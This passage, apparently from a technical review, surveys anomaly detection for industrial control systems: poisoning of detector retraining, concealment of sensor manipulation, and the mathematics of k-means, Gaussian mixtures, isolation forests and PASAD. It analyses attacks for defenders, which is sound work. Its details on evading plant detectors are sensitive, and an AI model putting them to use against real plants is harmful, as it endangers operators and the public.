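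The attacker controlled one or more sensors and knew the detector's design and settings. The attacker also had to either know when retraining took place or repeat the contamination. The false training data had to avoid triggering alerts, because the detector learned only from data it had accepted.

Contamination was harder in the running simulation than in a fixed recording. The controllers reacted to the false readings and disturbed other signals, which could set off the detector. Sometimes the plant shut down earlier than the attacker wanted. Most of the attacks also needed a long sequence of false data, often longer than the original training data. These difficulties give a defender time and evidence. Kravchik and colleagues conclude that researchers need to test such attacks on processes that respond to the false data.

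They also tested three mitigations:

- **A lower threshold.** The attacker needed more false data, and below a certain threshold the contamination failed. A threshold that is too low produces false alarms.
- **Longer input sequences.** A detector that judges more readings at once was harder to contaminate. On SWaT, going from one reading to 40 reduced its average F1 only from 0.846 to 0.824.
- **Two detectors in parallel.** One used short sequences and the other long ones. For the larger of two attacks on synthetic data, the attacker needed 62 samples of false data to defeat the pair, compared with eight and five for the detectors separately.

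Attack readings can end up in the normal training data without a live attack on the sensors, for example when someone mislabels an old attack as normal or a faulty export mixes attack and normal readings. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) simulated such mistakes with 11 detectors on SWaT. The study added randomly chosen attack readings equal to 1% of the normal training data, or about 46 minutes of attack for more than three days of normal operation.

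Three detectors lost more than half of their F1. All three compare a reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, using distances, local density or angles. The worst affected fell from 0.87 to 0.31. A sequence autoencoder had the highest F1 on clean data, 0.88, and fell to 0.44. An isolation forest, a low-rank method, a histogram method and a one-class support vector machine lost at most 0.07 F1 in any condition, including contamination of up to 10%.

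This is probably because a single attack reading in the training data gives similar attack readings a close neighbour, while methods that summarise the whole dataset are barely affected by it. But the test may exaggerate the difference. Ozbek and colleagues split the readings at random for every model except the sequence model, so an attack reading in the training data could come from one second before an attack reading in the test data, making it an unusually close neighbour. The isolation forest was stable, but it missed 42% of attacked readings even with clean training data.

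Leaving the detector unchanged is also risky. Shi and colleagues applied a fixed threshold from SWaT's training data to its later recording, and for four of their five detectors it flagged 78% to 80% of normal readings. The reference, meaning the average and spread of residuals in normal operation, no longer described the plant. Updating it regularly raised the ROC area for GDN on WADI from 0.45 to 0.79, but reduced GeCo's on SWaT from 0.89 to 0.52. Pausing the updates while alarms were high didn't always prevent a long attack from becoming part of the new reference.

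Contamination leaves evidence in the stored data. A plant that keeps its old recordings and earlier versions of the detector can run an earlier version and the current one on the same readings and investigate where they disagree. It also needs a test recording that an attacker or a faulty export couldn't have changed. Ozbek and colleagues assumed throughout that they had one, which they admit may be optimistic.

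### How realistic are these attackers?

Many of these results come from editing recorded sensor readings, which assumes that the attacker can access the whole plant at once, without delays or network faults. In a real plant, sensors report to different controllers, and an intruder at one controller may be unable to read or change the traffic from another.

In a 2024 paper, *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Murillo and colleagues reviewed nine published approaches and found serious obstacles to five. Some require recordings of the plant under attack, but collecting those would set off the detector the attacker wants to avoid. Others require the attacker to know future readings or to rewrite past ones in the plant's archive. One requires the equations that govern the plant. Erba and colleagues expected no particular difficulty with the other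 four beyond the knowledge each assumes. Three of those four come from earlier papers by Erba and coauthors, so an independent assessment would be useful.

Kravchik and colleagues considered a more limited intruder, who replaces or reprograms a remote sensor but can't enter the protected network behind it. They argue that this intruder is much more realistic than one who controls both the sensors and the internal network. This intruder can't show the controller one value and the detector another, so any false reading also affects the process, which may react in ways that reveal the attack.

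Hiding data from a detector is also different from harming the process. Erba and colleagues use "evasion" only for changes to what the detector sees, and treat the physical manipulation as a separate step. They emulated the C-Town network with a simulated water system and realistic network traffic, then compared an autoencoder's recall with and without concealment:

| Physical manipulation | Recall, nothing hidden | Recall, with concealment |
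|---|---|---|
| A tank runs low after false commands to its pumps | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| The same tank runs low after a false level reading | 1.00 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| A second tank overflows | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.47 |
| A third tank overflows | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
| A fourth tank overflows | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.91 to 0.92 |

The manipulations in the first two rows have the same physical effect, but one was easier to detect than the other even without concealment. Concealment made little difference in many cases, and it sometimes raised recall for the second and third tanks. The largest fall in recall, from 0.25 to 0.05, was partly accidental. Replaying several network packets caused an error that stopped some readings from updating, and the detector rated the resulting mixture as more normal than a clean replay.

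A missed attack may also have done no harm. A shorter version of the second tank's manipulation raised almost no alarms, but the tank didn't overflow either. Counting that attack simply as a detector failure would overstate the danger.

The effects in the table are small partly because most of the concealments replayed only one to four of the 39 variables. But Erba and colleagues also tested a method from *Constrained Concealment Attacks* that alters every reading and doesn't require knowledge of the detector's internals. On edited recordings of C-Town, that method had reduced the recall of the same type of detector from 0.60 to 0.14. In the emulation, it reduced recall from 0.86 to 0.81 in one case, from 1.00 to 0.80 in another and from 0.25 to 0.11 in a third. The attacks weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that results from edited recordings can make concealment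 look easier than it would be in a working plant.

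## How do clustering, Gaussian mixtures and isolation forests score a reading?

K-means clustering, Gaussian mixtures and isolation forests can all learn from recordings without labelled attacks. K-means scores a reading by its distance from the nearest of a few typical points, a Gaussian mixture by how improbable the reading is, and an isolation forest by how few random cuts separate it from other readings. None needs a model of the plant's physics, and all three run on modest hardware.

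To see how the three methods differ, suppose two sensors on the water tank's pump measure the flow of water and the electrical power the pump draws. Engineers rescale both so that normal readings have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Their correlation is 0.9, because the pump draws more power when it moves more water. At (1.5, 1.5), flow and power are both 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the pump is working hard. At (1.5, −1.5), it is moving a lot of water on unusually little power. Each value is ordinary by itself, but the combination almost never occurs in normal operation.

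### K-means and the distance to a centre

Training a k-means detector starts with *k* centres, often *k* training readings picked at random, and repeats two steps. The program assigns every reading to its nearest centre, and then moves each centre to the average of its readings. It stops when the assignments no longer change. If *c*(*i*) is the centre assigned to reading *xᵢ*, neither step can increase the total squared distance

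Σᵢ ‖*xᵢ* − μ_c(i)‖².

The procedure therefore always ends, though sometimes at a poor solution. Engineers usually run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

For example, six readings of the pump's power might be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 kilowatts on standby, and 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 when running. If the centres start at 0.1 and 0.2, only the reading of 0.1 belongs to the first centre in the first round, so the second centre moves to the average of the other five, 3.1. In the next round, all three standby readings are closer to the first centre, so the centres move to 0.2 and 5.0 and stay there.

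The anomaly score of a new reading is its distance from the nearest centre,

*s*(*x*) = minₖ ‖*x* − μₖ‖.

A reading of 2.5 kilowatts, halfway between standby and running, scores 2.3. With only one centre, at the overall average of 2.6, the same reading would score 0.1 and look more normal than any reading in the training data. With six centres, every training reading would score zero, and the detector would have memorised the recording, noise included. The number of clusters is thus a serious choice, and the total squared distance can't settle it, because adding centres always allows a smaller total. One common guide is the silhouette, which compares a reading's average distance *a* to its own cluster with its average distance *b* to the nearest other cluster:

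silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

It is close to 1 for a reading well inside its cluster and negative for one that would fit better elsewhere.

In the two-sensor example, a single centre is at (0, 0). Both readings are √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.12 from it, so they get the same score and no threshold can separate them. The score depends only on distance, not direction, whereas normal readings spread widely along the line where flow and power rise together and very little across it.

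A second centre helps separate the odd reading from the ordinary one. The two centres are near (0.78, 0.78) and (−0.78, −0.78), so the ordinary reading is 1.02 from its nearest centre and the odd reading is 2.39 from its nearest. But about 1.2% of normal readings are also more than 2.39 from their nearest centre, so a detector that caught the odd reading would raise false alarms on those readings too. More centres would follow the diagonal more closely.

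### Gaussian mixtures and Mahalanobis distance

A Gaussian mixture describes normal data as a weighted sum of bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud has a centre μₖ, a weight *wₖ* and a covariance matrix *Vₖ*, which records how widely each sensor varies and how the sensors vary together. The density at a reading *x* from *d* sensors is

*p*(*x*) = Σₖ *wₖ* (2π)^(−*d*/2) |*Vₖ*|^(−1/2) exp(−*Dₖ*²/2),

where *Dₖ* is the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of cloud *k*:

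*Dₖ*² = (*x* − μₖ)ᵀ *Vₖ*⁻¹ (*x* − μₖ).

This distance measures a deviation against the normal spread in its own direction. For the two sensors, with flow *a*, power *b* and a single cloud,

*D*² = (*a*² − 1.8*ab* + *b*²) / 0.19.

The readings (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are both a straight-line distance of 2.12 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 0.45/0.19 = 2.4 and 8.55/0.19 = 45. The variance is 1.9 along the diagonal and 0.1 across it, so the first reading is about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and the second is 6.7.

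If normal readings really follow one Gaussian cloud, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per sensor. For two sensors, the share of normal readings above a threshold θ is simply *e*^(−θ/2). A threshold of 9.2 therefore gives a false-positive rate of 1%, and the odd reading exceeds it almost five times over. The scores compare as follows:

| Score | (1.5, 1.5) | Normal readings that score higher | (1.5, −1.5) | Normal readings that score higher |
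|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, one centre | 2.12 | 13% | 2.12 | 13% |
| Distance, two centres | 1.02 | 21% | 2.39 | 1.2% |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 2.4 | 31% | 45 | One in six billion |

To train a mixture of several clouds, the program must work out which readings belong to which cloud and what shape each cloud has, and each answer depends on the other. The expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between them. In the expectation step, it divides each reading among the clouds in proportion to how well they explain it:

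*rᵢₖ* = *wₖ* *pₖ*(*xᵢ*) / Σⱼ *wⱼ* *pⱼ*(*xᵢ*),

where *pₖ* is the density of cloud *k* alone. If two equally weighted clouds have densities of 0.06 and 0.02 at a reading, three quarters of it goes to the first and one quarter to the second. In the maximisation step, the program recalculates each cloud from its shares. With *Nₖ* = Σᵢ *rᵢₖ* and *N* readings in total,

*wₖ* = *Nₖ* / *N*,

μₖ = Σᵢ *rᵢₖ* *xᵢ* / *Nₖ*,

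*Vₖ* = Σᵢ *rᵢₖ* (*xᵢ* − μₖ)(*xᵢ* − μₖ)ᵀ / *Nₖ*.

The likelihood of the training data never falls between rounds, and the program stops when the increase becomes very small. If all the clouds were round, with the same width and weight, and each reading belonged entirely to the closest one, these steps would reduce to k-means.

The anomaly score is usually the negative log-likelihood, −log *p*(*x*), which is 2.2 for the ordinary reading in the example and 23.5 for the odd one. Engineers often set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores from a separate recording of normal operation, so the clouds don't have to fit perfectly.

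The score also depends on how common and how spread out each cloud is. Suppose a pump is on standby half the time, with a standard deviation of 0.05 kilowatts, and starting up 2% of the time, with a standard deviation of one kilowatt. If the two clouds are far apart, a reading at the startup average gets the same score as a standby reading 3.5 standard deviations from the standby average. A threshold strict enough to flag that standby reading would also flag every startup reading. Scoring by the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cloud avoids this, but it treats a rare mode as no more suspicious than a common one.

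The analyst must again choose the number of clouds. A common choice minimises the Bayesian information criterion, *q* ln *N* − 2 ln *L*, where *L* is the likelihood and *q* the number of fitted values. The first term penalises complexity and the second rewards a better fit. Maximising likelihood alone can also produce absurd solutions, because a cloud that settles on one reading can shrink towards zero width, and its density there then grows without limit. A valve that stayed open throughout training causes a similar problem, because its variance is zero. Software commonly adds a small constant to every variance, and that constant then determines how strongly the detector reacts if the valve closes.

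*ADBench* (2022), a benchmark of anomaly detectors, uses the term "dependency anomalies" for readings like (1.5, −1.5), which break the normal relation between sensors. It simulates them by drawing each sensor's value independently. Many of the simulated readings are harder to detect than (1.5, −1.5), because independent values often fit the normal relation by chance. If flow and power were independent, about 65% of their readings would still fall below the threshold of 9.2. Even a detector given the true distribution would therefore miss most of them at a 1% false-positive rate, unless it combined evidence from several readings.

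### Isolation forests and random cuts

*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) proposed a detector that separates anomalies directly instead of building a profile of normal data. It relies on anomalies being few and different, so that a few random splits of the data are enough to separate one from the other readings.

To build a tree, the program draws a random sample of *n* training readings, typically 256. It picks one sensor at random and splits the sample in two at a random value between that sensor's lowest and highest values in the sample. It then splits each group the same way until a group contains a single reading or the tree reaches a depth limit, usually eight splits for 256 readings. A forest often has 100 trees, each built from its own sample.

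A new reading passes down every tree, going to one side or the other at each cut. Its path length *h* is the number of cuts it passes. If the depth limit left several training readings together at the end of the path, the standard algorithm adds an estimate of the cuts still needed to separate them. The score is

*s*(*x*) = 2^(−E(*h*)/*c*(*n*)),

where E(*h*) is the average path over all the trees and *c*(*n*) is the average for a tree of that size:

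*c*(*n*) = 2*H*(*n* − 1) − 2(*n* − 1)/*n*, with *H*(*i*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*i* ≈ ln *i* + 0.577.

The survey *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (Cao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that this formula comes from the analysis of binary search trees, which have the same structure as isolation trees. The term *c*(*n*) is the average length of an unsuccessful search in such a tree. For 256 readings, *H*(255) is about 6.12, so *c* is 12.24 − 1.99, or about 10.2. A reading with an average path of four scores 2^(−4/10.2) = 0.76, and one with an average path of 10.2 scores 0.5. The score lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't the probability of an attack.

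Each cut uses one sensor, which makes the broken relation between flow and power harder to detect. No single cut on either sensor can isolate (1.5, −1.5), because many normal readings have a flow of 1.5 and many others have a power of −1.5. Isolating it takes a combination, such as a cut that keeps only readings with a flow above 1.0, followed by a cut on power. Nearly all normal readings in that group have above-average power, so the odd one is soon alone or almost alone. Random cuts will sometimes produce such a combination, so the odd reading will probably score higher than the ordinary one, but many trees will make their first few cuts elsewhere. A cut on the difference between flow and power would isolate it immediately, because the difference is 3.0 for the odd reading and rarely exceeds 1.3 in either direction during normal operation.

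Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, mapped the errors that such cuts cause. In one test, normal data formed two clusters, around (0, 10) and (10, 0). The forest also gave low anomaly scores to the empty regions near (0, 0) and (10, 10), which Hariri and colleagues call "ghost" clusters. The ghosts appear because cuts that divide one cluster continue across the empty space, where they cross the cuts that divide the other. In a plant, the two real clusters could come from a pair of pumps that take turns. The ghosts would then be the states in which both pumps run or neither does, which an operator would want to know about.

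Their remedy was to cut at random angles, which removed these artefacts without taking appreciably longer to compute. A more recent variant, *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026), makes some angles more likely than others, so the forest can react more strongly to chosen features. Engineers who know which sensors belong together can take the simpler option of adding the difference between flow and power as a third input, on which ordinary cuts will work.

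Cao and colleagues describe other ways to divide the space, including iNNE, which draws a sphere around each sampled reading. Each sphere extends to the nearest other sampled reading, so the spheres are small where data are dense. A new reading outside every sphere gets the maximum score of 1. The odd pump reading is far from the diagonal where the sampled readings lie, so it would probably fall outside most of the spheres.

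A different weakness appears when the training data contain no attacks, as is usual for plants. In *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*, a later paper, Liu, Ting and Zhou report that the forest works well in this case. Sternby, Thormarker and Liljenstam, in *Anomaly Detection Forest* (2020), disagree. All the cuts lie within the range of the training data, so a forest cannot distinguish a value slightly beyond that range from one far beyond it. Suppose a group of training readings runs from 0 to 10, with the second-highest at 9. If the next cut uses that sensor, it isolates the top of the range with probability

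(10 − 9) / (10 − 0) = 10%.

New readings of 11 and 1,000 both follow the same path as the training reading of 10 and get the same score. The isolation forest also never splits on a sensor that was constant in training, so a later change in that sensor can't affect the score.

Sternby and colleagues' version of the isolation forest adds cuts outside the observed range to create empty branches. A new reading that lands in an empty branch near the top of the tree gets a high score. They report better results than the standard forest across 14 public datasets.

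### The contamination setting

An isolation forest flags readings that score above a threshold. Users usually set this threshold through a parameter called contamination, the share of the training data they believe is anomalous. If contamination is 0.05, the software sets the threshold so that 5% of training readings score above it. The default threshold in the Python library scikit-learn is 0.5. Changing contamination moves only the threshold, so the trees, the ranking of readings and the area under the ROC curve stay the same.

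The setting's name is misleading when the training data contain no anomalies, because the setting then becomes a target for the false-positive rate. At one reading a second, a rate of 5% produces 180 false alarms an hour. In a recording with 99,000 normal readings and 1,000 attacked ones, it would produce 4,950 false alarms, and precision could not exceed 17% even if the detector flagged every attacked reading.

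When attack readings actually leaked into the training data in a test by Ozbek and colleagues, the isolation forest lost little of its F1, probably because each tree is built on a small sample. If 1% of the training readings come from attacks, a sample of 256 contains only two or three attack readings, often too few to form a dense group. A Gaussian mixture trained on the same data could fit a separate Gaussian to a long, uniform attack.

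### Operating modes, many sensors and order in time

A plant that starts up, runs, cleans its filters and shuts down produces several kinds of normal data. K-means and Gaussian mixtures can give each mode its own cluster if the training recording includes it, but rare modes can still be mistaken for anomalies. If a building's heating system takes half an hour to start up every morning and half an hour to shut down every evening, those two modes take up about 4% of the day. With contamination set to 5%, they could account for most of the 5% of readings that the software flags.

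More sensors make a broken relation harder to detect. Suppose the plant has the flow and power sensors and 80 others, each with independent noise of variance one. Together, the others add about 80, give or take 13, to the squared distance from a k-means centre, while the odd pump reading adds only 4.5. *High Dimensional Outlier Detection Survey* describes this as masking and dilution, in which ordinary noise in many dimensions hides a real deviation in a few.

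Mahalanobis distance reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. The squared-distance threshold for a 1% false-positive rate rises from 9.2 with two sensors to about 115 with 82. The odd reading's squared distance would average 125 across all 82 sensors, so it would usually raise an alarm. A pump reading with a squared distance of 20 on the two sensors alone would be a one-in-22,000 event, but its squared distance across the full plant would average only 100, so it would usually pass. One remedy is to score small groups of related sensors separately, although every extra detector adds its own false alarms.

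A full covariance matrix also requires a lot of data, because it has *d*(*d* + 1)/2 separate entries for *d* sensors. For the 43 variables of the simulated C-Town water network, each cloud needs 946 entries, plus 43 values for its centre. Ten clouds would have nearly 10,000 fitted values, more than the number of hourly readings in a year. Engineers can reduce the covariance entries to 43 per cloud by assuming that the sensors within a cloud are independent. However, a one-cloud model of the pump would then give (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) the same score again.

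All three methods also ignore time order when they score readings one by one, so shuffling a day's readings would not change any reading's score. To capture order, engineers can add the change since the previous reading as an input, or combine several consecutive readings into a single input vector. But 40 readings from 82 sensors make 3,280 inputs, and one covariance matrix for them has about 5.4 million distinct entries. PASAD avoids this growth by following one sensor at a time.

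### Early evidence from process control

*A clustering-based approach to detect cyber attacks in process control systems* (Kiss, Genge and Haller, 2015) used a Gaussian mixture to cluster physical measurements from a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, and the silhouette to assess the clusters. The mixture did better than k-means, though this was a small test, with three attacks on one simulation. The result fits the two-sensor example, since readings from a controlled process tend to vary together and form elongated clouds.

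In *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2016), Iturbe, Camacho and colleagues objected that Kiss and colleagues had considered only attacks as causes of abnormal readings, so ordinary faults could be mistaken for attacks. To illustrate this, Iturbe and colleagues simulated the same plant twice, once with a raw material running out and once with an attacker closing the valve that supplied it. The flow reading fell in almost the same way both times, and the plant later shut itself down at the same point.

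No score from that flow reading could distinguish the two causes. Iturbe and colleagues had some success by comparing the data at the controllers with the data at the process. The two records agree during a fault but differ when an attacker alters messages between the controllers and the process. A plant can make this comparison only if it has a trustworthy record from the process side.

### Seventeen algorithms on office networks

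In a much larger comparison, *Unsupervised Anomaly Detectors to Detect Intrusions in the Current Threat Landscape*, Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2021) tested 17 algorithms on 11 datasets published between 2009 and 2018. They separated the data by type of attack, which gave 51 combinations of dataset and attack. The 867 test runs took about 25 days of computing. The algorithms included k-means, the isolation forest and the one-class support vector machine (SVM), but not a Gaussian mixture. The one-class SVM learns a boundary around most of the training data and scores a reading by its position relative to that boundary.

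Zoppi and colleagues scored detectors mainly by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. Self-organising maps, a kind of neural network that arranges data on a grid by similarity, tied with the one-class SVM for the highest average, 0.54. The isolation forest was close behind, followed by several clustering methods, which Zoppi and colleagues recommended where training has to be fast. Methods based only on nearest neighbours averaged 0.38.

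Scores varied widely around these averages. The one-class SVM and self-organising maps had equal averages, but the SVM was the best algorithm in 16 of the 51 cases and the maps in only five. Within each family of algorithms, scores had a standard deviation of 0.31 to 0.33, about twice the gap between the best averages and those of the nearest-neighbour methods. The choice of dataset mattered even more. The average over all 17 algorithms was 0.75 on one network traffic dataset and about 0.05 on an Android malware dataset.

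The study is now mainly of historical interest for physical plants. Its datasets describe computer networks and smartphones, with features such as bytes sent and connection duration. Each test used only three features, so the results show little about how the algorithms would handle many related sensors. Zoppi and colleagues also chose those features by how much they revealed about the attack labels, and tuned each algorithm on a small labelled portion of the data. A plant that has never recorded an attack couldn't do this, even though the algorithms themselves learn without labels.

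### Different anomalies suit different detectors

Later benchmarks help to explain why the Florence results varied so much. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* reports that *ADBench* compared 14 unsupervised detectors on 57 datasets and found none that was statistically better overall. The detectors differed more clearly when *ADBench* tested one type of artificial anomaly at a time. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a reading with the density around its neighbours, was best for local anomalies, which stand out only from nearby data. Distance to the nearest neighbours worked best for global anomalies, which are far from the rest of the data. According to *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026), methods based on projections and variance find clustered anomalies more reliably.

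*Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023) found a similar division without using artificial anomalies. When it grouped datasets by which algorithms did well on them, about a quarter were local problems and three quarters were global ones. An average over many datasets or attacks therefore depends on how many of each kind the researchers happened to include.

### A reversal in building automation

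*Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (Manzella and Hastings, 2026) describes a simulated office building's heating and cooling system, in which a controller exchanges messages with an air handler, a chiller and two units that regulate the air supply to separate zones. BACnet is a common protocol for such equipment. The detectors scored each network packet using 41 features, including the number of packets in the last second, the type of request and the change in a reported value. Manzella and Hastings left out network addresses because all the attack packets came from a single machine, and the detectors could have learned to flag any unfamiliar address.

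They trained five detectors on normal traffic and tested them on six attacks. One of the five, the Elliptic Envelope, fits a single Gaussian cloud and scores by Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the F1 of three of them:

| Attack | Isolation forest | One-class SVM | Single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of requests to read values | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Flood of device-discovery broadcasts | 0.003 | 0.992 | 0.990 |
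| Reconnaissance of the network | 0.013 | 0.959 | 0.450 |
| Tampering with important settings | 0.883 | 0.786 | 0.242 |
| Sudden false sensor values | 0.730 | 0.773 | 0.172 |
| Replayed sensor values | 0.727 | 0.684 | 0.276 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.864 | 0.520 |

The one-class SVM has by far the best average of the three, but half of the attacks are noisy and produce many packets. On the three quieter attacks, the isolation forest averages 0.78 and the one-class SVM 0.75. The forest does better on tampering because it raises fewer false alarms. Both caught almost the same share of attack packets, 92% and 93%, but for every 100 attack packets the forest raised about 17 false alarms and the SVM about 44.

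The isolation forest flagged 0.4% of the packets in the read flood and 0.1% in the broadcast flood, compared with about 5% of the normal packets it was trained on, because its contamination setting was 0.05. It therefore scored the flood packets as more normal than normal traffic, which a low F1 alone does not show. An attack that sends about 100 requests a second was stealthy against this detector, although a simple packet counter would have caught it.

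Manzella and Hastings do not explain this failure, but the way the forest works suggests two reasons. First, a flood consists of copies of a common request, so its packets match ordinary traffic on most features and differ mainly in their rate. If all 41 features varied, only about one in 41 of the forest's cuts would use the packet count. Second, the forest has the limitation that Sternby and colleagues describe, so a packet count far above the training range scores no higher than the largest count in training. Mahalanobis distance keeps growing as the count rises, which may be why the single Gaussian did so well on the floods.

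The single Gaussian did badly on tampering and false values, although the two-sensor example might suggest that it would detect broken relations well. That example assumes a bell-shaped cloud, but most of the 41 features are yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a packet contains a certain field, and one Gaussian describes such data poorly. A mixture might have done better, but the study did not test one.

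Two details of the test favour high scores. Manzella and Hastings chose each detector's settings by its F1 on the sudden false values, one of the six test attacks, so the results for that attack are probably optimistic. Attack packets also outnumbered normal ones in the test data, which makes the scores of 0.99 less impressive than they look. If 90% of the packets in a recording belonged to a flood, a detector that raised an alarm on every packet would have an F1 of 0.95.

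In the replay test, the attacker sent old readings in extra messages from another machine and left the sensors' own messages in place. A detector could notice the unusual commands even when the values in them were normal. The F1 of about 0.7 is therefore weak evidence of how these detectors would handle old readings that arrive in the usual messages at the usual times.

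## How does PASAD detect a change in a sensor's pattern?

PASAD depends on the order of the readings, unlike k-means, Gaussian mixtures and isolation forests. It divides one sensor's history into short overlapping windows, learns the few shapes that recur in them, and measures how far the latest window is from the normal ones.

PASAD is also non-parametric, so it doesn't assume that normal readings follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. It has no description of what an attack looks like and needs only a recording of normal operation to compare against. Aoudi contrasts this with machine-learning detectors whose features engineers must select and combine, which takes a lot of tuning and makes it hard to tell where an attack is. PASAD takes raw readings from one sensor, so an alarm points to that sensor. Engineers still have to choose the length of the training recording, the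 length of the window, the number of shapes to keep and the threshold.

### Cutting a history into windows

Suppose the pressure gauge in the floor of the water tank gives six readings while the level is steady: 29.9, 30.1, 30.0, 30.2, 29.8 and 30.0 kilopascals. With a window of three readings, PASAD arranges them like this:

| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest reading | 29.9 | 30.1 | 30.0 | 30.2 |
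| Middle reading | 30.1 | 30.0 | 30.2 | 29.8 |
| Newest reading | 30.0 | 30.2 | 29.8 | 30.0 |

In general, *N* readings and a window of length *L* give *K* = *N* − *L* + 1 windows, which form the columns of a matrix *X*. Windows are much longer in practice. For the simulated chemical plant, Maurya and colleagues used a window of 500 readings, which covers five hours of operation.

### Singular value decomposition

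The next step finds the shapes that the windows have in common. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple layers:

*X* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + σ₃*u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each *u* is a shape, a vector of *L* numbers that has length one and is at right angles to all the other shapes. The matching *v* gives the relative amount of that shape in each window, and σ, the singular value, gives the layer's overall strength. The layers are ordered from strongest to weakest. The first shape, scaled separately for each window, reproduces the matrix with the smallest squared error possible for a single shape. The second does the same for what remains after subtracting the first layer. The first *r* layers together give the best approximation possible with *r* shapes.

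In the table above, the first shape is almost flat, with three nearly equal numbers of about 0.577. It accounts for 99.998% of the sum of the squared readings, and the other two shapes describe only ripples. For a tank that fills and empties, the leading shapes might be a level, a slope and a bend. Random noise has no recurring shape and spreads over all *L* directions, so discarding most of the directions also discards most of the noise. Maurya and colleagues got their best results with three shapes on both simulations they used.

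The method comes from singular spectrum analysis, which statisticians use to separate trends and cycles from noise and often to forecast a series. PASAD uses only the separation step.

### Scoring the newest window

Let *U* be the matrix whose columns are the *r* leading shapes. For each new reading, PASAD takes the latest window *x* and calculates *U*ᵀ*x*, a list of *r* numbers that gives the amount of each shape in the window. The centre *c* is the average of these lists over the training windows, and the departure score is the squared distance from it:

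*D* = ‖*U*ᵀ*x* − *c*‖².

PASAD raises an alarm when *D* crosses the threshold. The calculation needs few operations because the shapes have unit length and are at right angles to one another, so ‖*U*ᵀ*x*‖ = ‖*UU*ᵀ*x*‖. Distances between the short lists therefore equal distances between the full noise-reduced windows, which the computer never has to construct. Aoudi and Almgren (2020) call this the "isometry trick" in *A Scalable Specification-Agnostic Multi-Sensor Anomaly Detection System for IIoT Environments*. With three shapes and a window of 500 readings, each score takes about 1,500 multiplications.

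In the small example, the highest score of the four training windows is 0.017, which becomes the threshold. A new window of 30.2, 30.1 and 30.2 scores 0.060 and raises an alarm. Each of those readings is within the range of the training data, but three high ones in a row are not normal. (Four windows are far too few for a real threshold, of course.)

This effect grows with window length and lets PASAD detect a manipulation that stays within the noise. Suppose a steady sensor has independent noise with a standard deviation of one, and a false offset adds 0.5 to every reading. The offset is hard to see in any single reading, but once it fills a window of *L* readings, it moves the coordinate for the flat shape by 0.5√*L*. The noise in that coordinate still has a standard deviation of one, so the shift is 2.5 standard deviations with 25 readings and five with 100.

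The longer window takes more time to fill with attacked readings, though. After 25 of them, the coordinate has moved by the full 2.5 in the 25-reading window but by only 1.25 in the 100-reading window.

### What the first tests found

Aoudi and colleagues tested PASAD in 2018 on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, on SWaT, and on data from a real water-distribution plant. The simulation included three stealthy attacks and two meant to cause direct damage. They reported that PASAD detected large deviations and subtle changes. They compared it with an autoregressive model, which predicts each reading from the sensor's previous ones. According to Maurya and colleagues, that model missed the stealthy attacks and detected the direct-damage attacks late.

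These results are hard to compare with later ones because, as *IPAL* points out, the evaluation was only visual. A plot can show that the departure score rises after an attack begins, but it doesn't give a recall or false-positive rate to compare with another detector's.

Outsiders can check only part of the work. The public repository of code and data, mikeliturbe's *PASAD*, includes the chemical-plant recordings but not the SWaT data, which others have to get from its owners, or the water-distribution data, which are confidential.

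*IPAL* adapted a Python version of PASAD and compared it with the original Matlab code on the chemical-plant data. The two versions produced identical departure scores and detected the attack at the same moment. This is good evidence that the published description is complete and the code does what the paper reports. It doesn't confirm the original findings on SWaT or the water-distribution plant.

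*IPAL* then counted detections in new runs on three testbed recordings. It compared PASAD with a neural network that predicts the plant's next state and with TABOR, which models how one sensor rises and falls as actuators switch. On the first stage of SWaT, PASAD detected six attacks, TABOR nine and the network ten, though the network raised 17 false alarms. PASAD's six included some that both other detectors missed. On the first stage of WADI, PASAD detected two attacks, TABOR four and the network eight. PASAD's training ran into computing limits on WADI, which may have hurt its performance.

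PASAD had the most trouble with false alarms on HAI's boiler, where it detected two attacks and raised 22 false alarms. The network also detected two, with five false alarms, while TABOR flagged most of the recording. *IPAL* describes the boiler data as much noisier than SWaT or WADI, with fewer clear repetitions, which makes it a poor match for PASAD because PASAD learns recurring shapes.

### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

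PASAD applies the same threshold to distance from the centre in every direction, so its boundary is a sphere, but the normal windows rarely form one. Suppose the windows have two coordinates, with a normal spread of 1.0 in one and 0.1 in the other. A sphere of radius 3 extends to three times the normal spread in the wide direction. A departure of 1.0 in the narrow direction is well inside the sphere, although it is ten times the normal spread in that direction.

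EPASAD, the variant by Maurya and colleagues, replaces the sphere with an ellipsoid that has a separate radius *aᵢ* for each coordinate *zᵢ* of the window. It raises an alarm when

Σᵢ (*zᵢ* − *mᵢ*)² / *aᵢ*² > 1 + ε,

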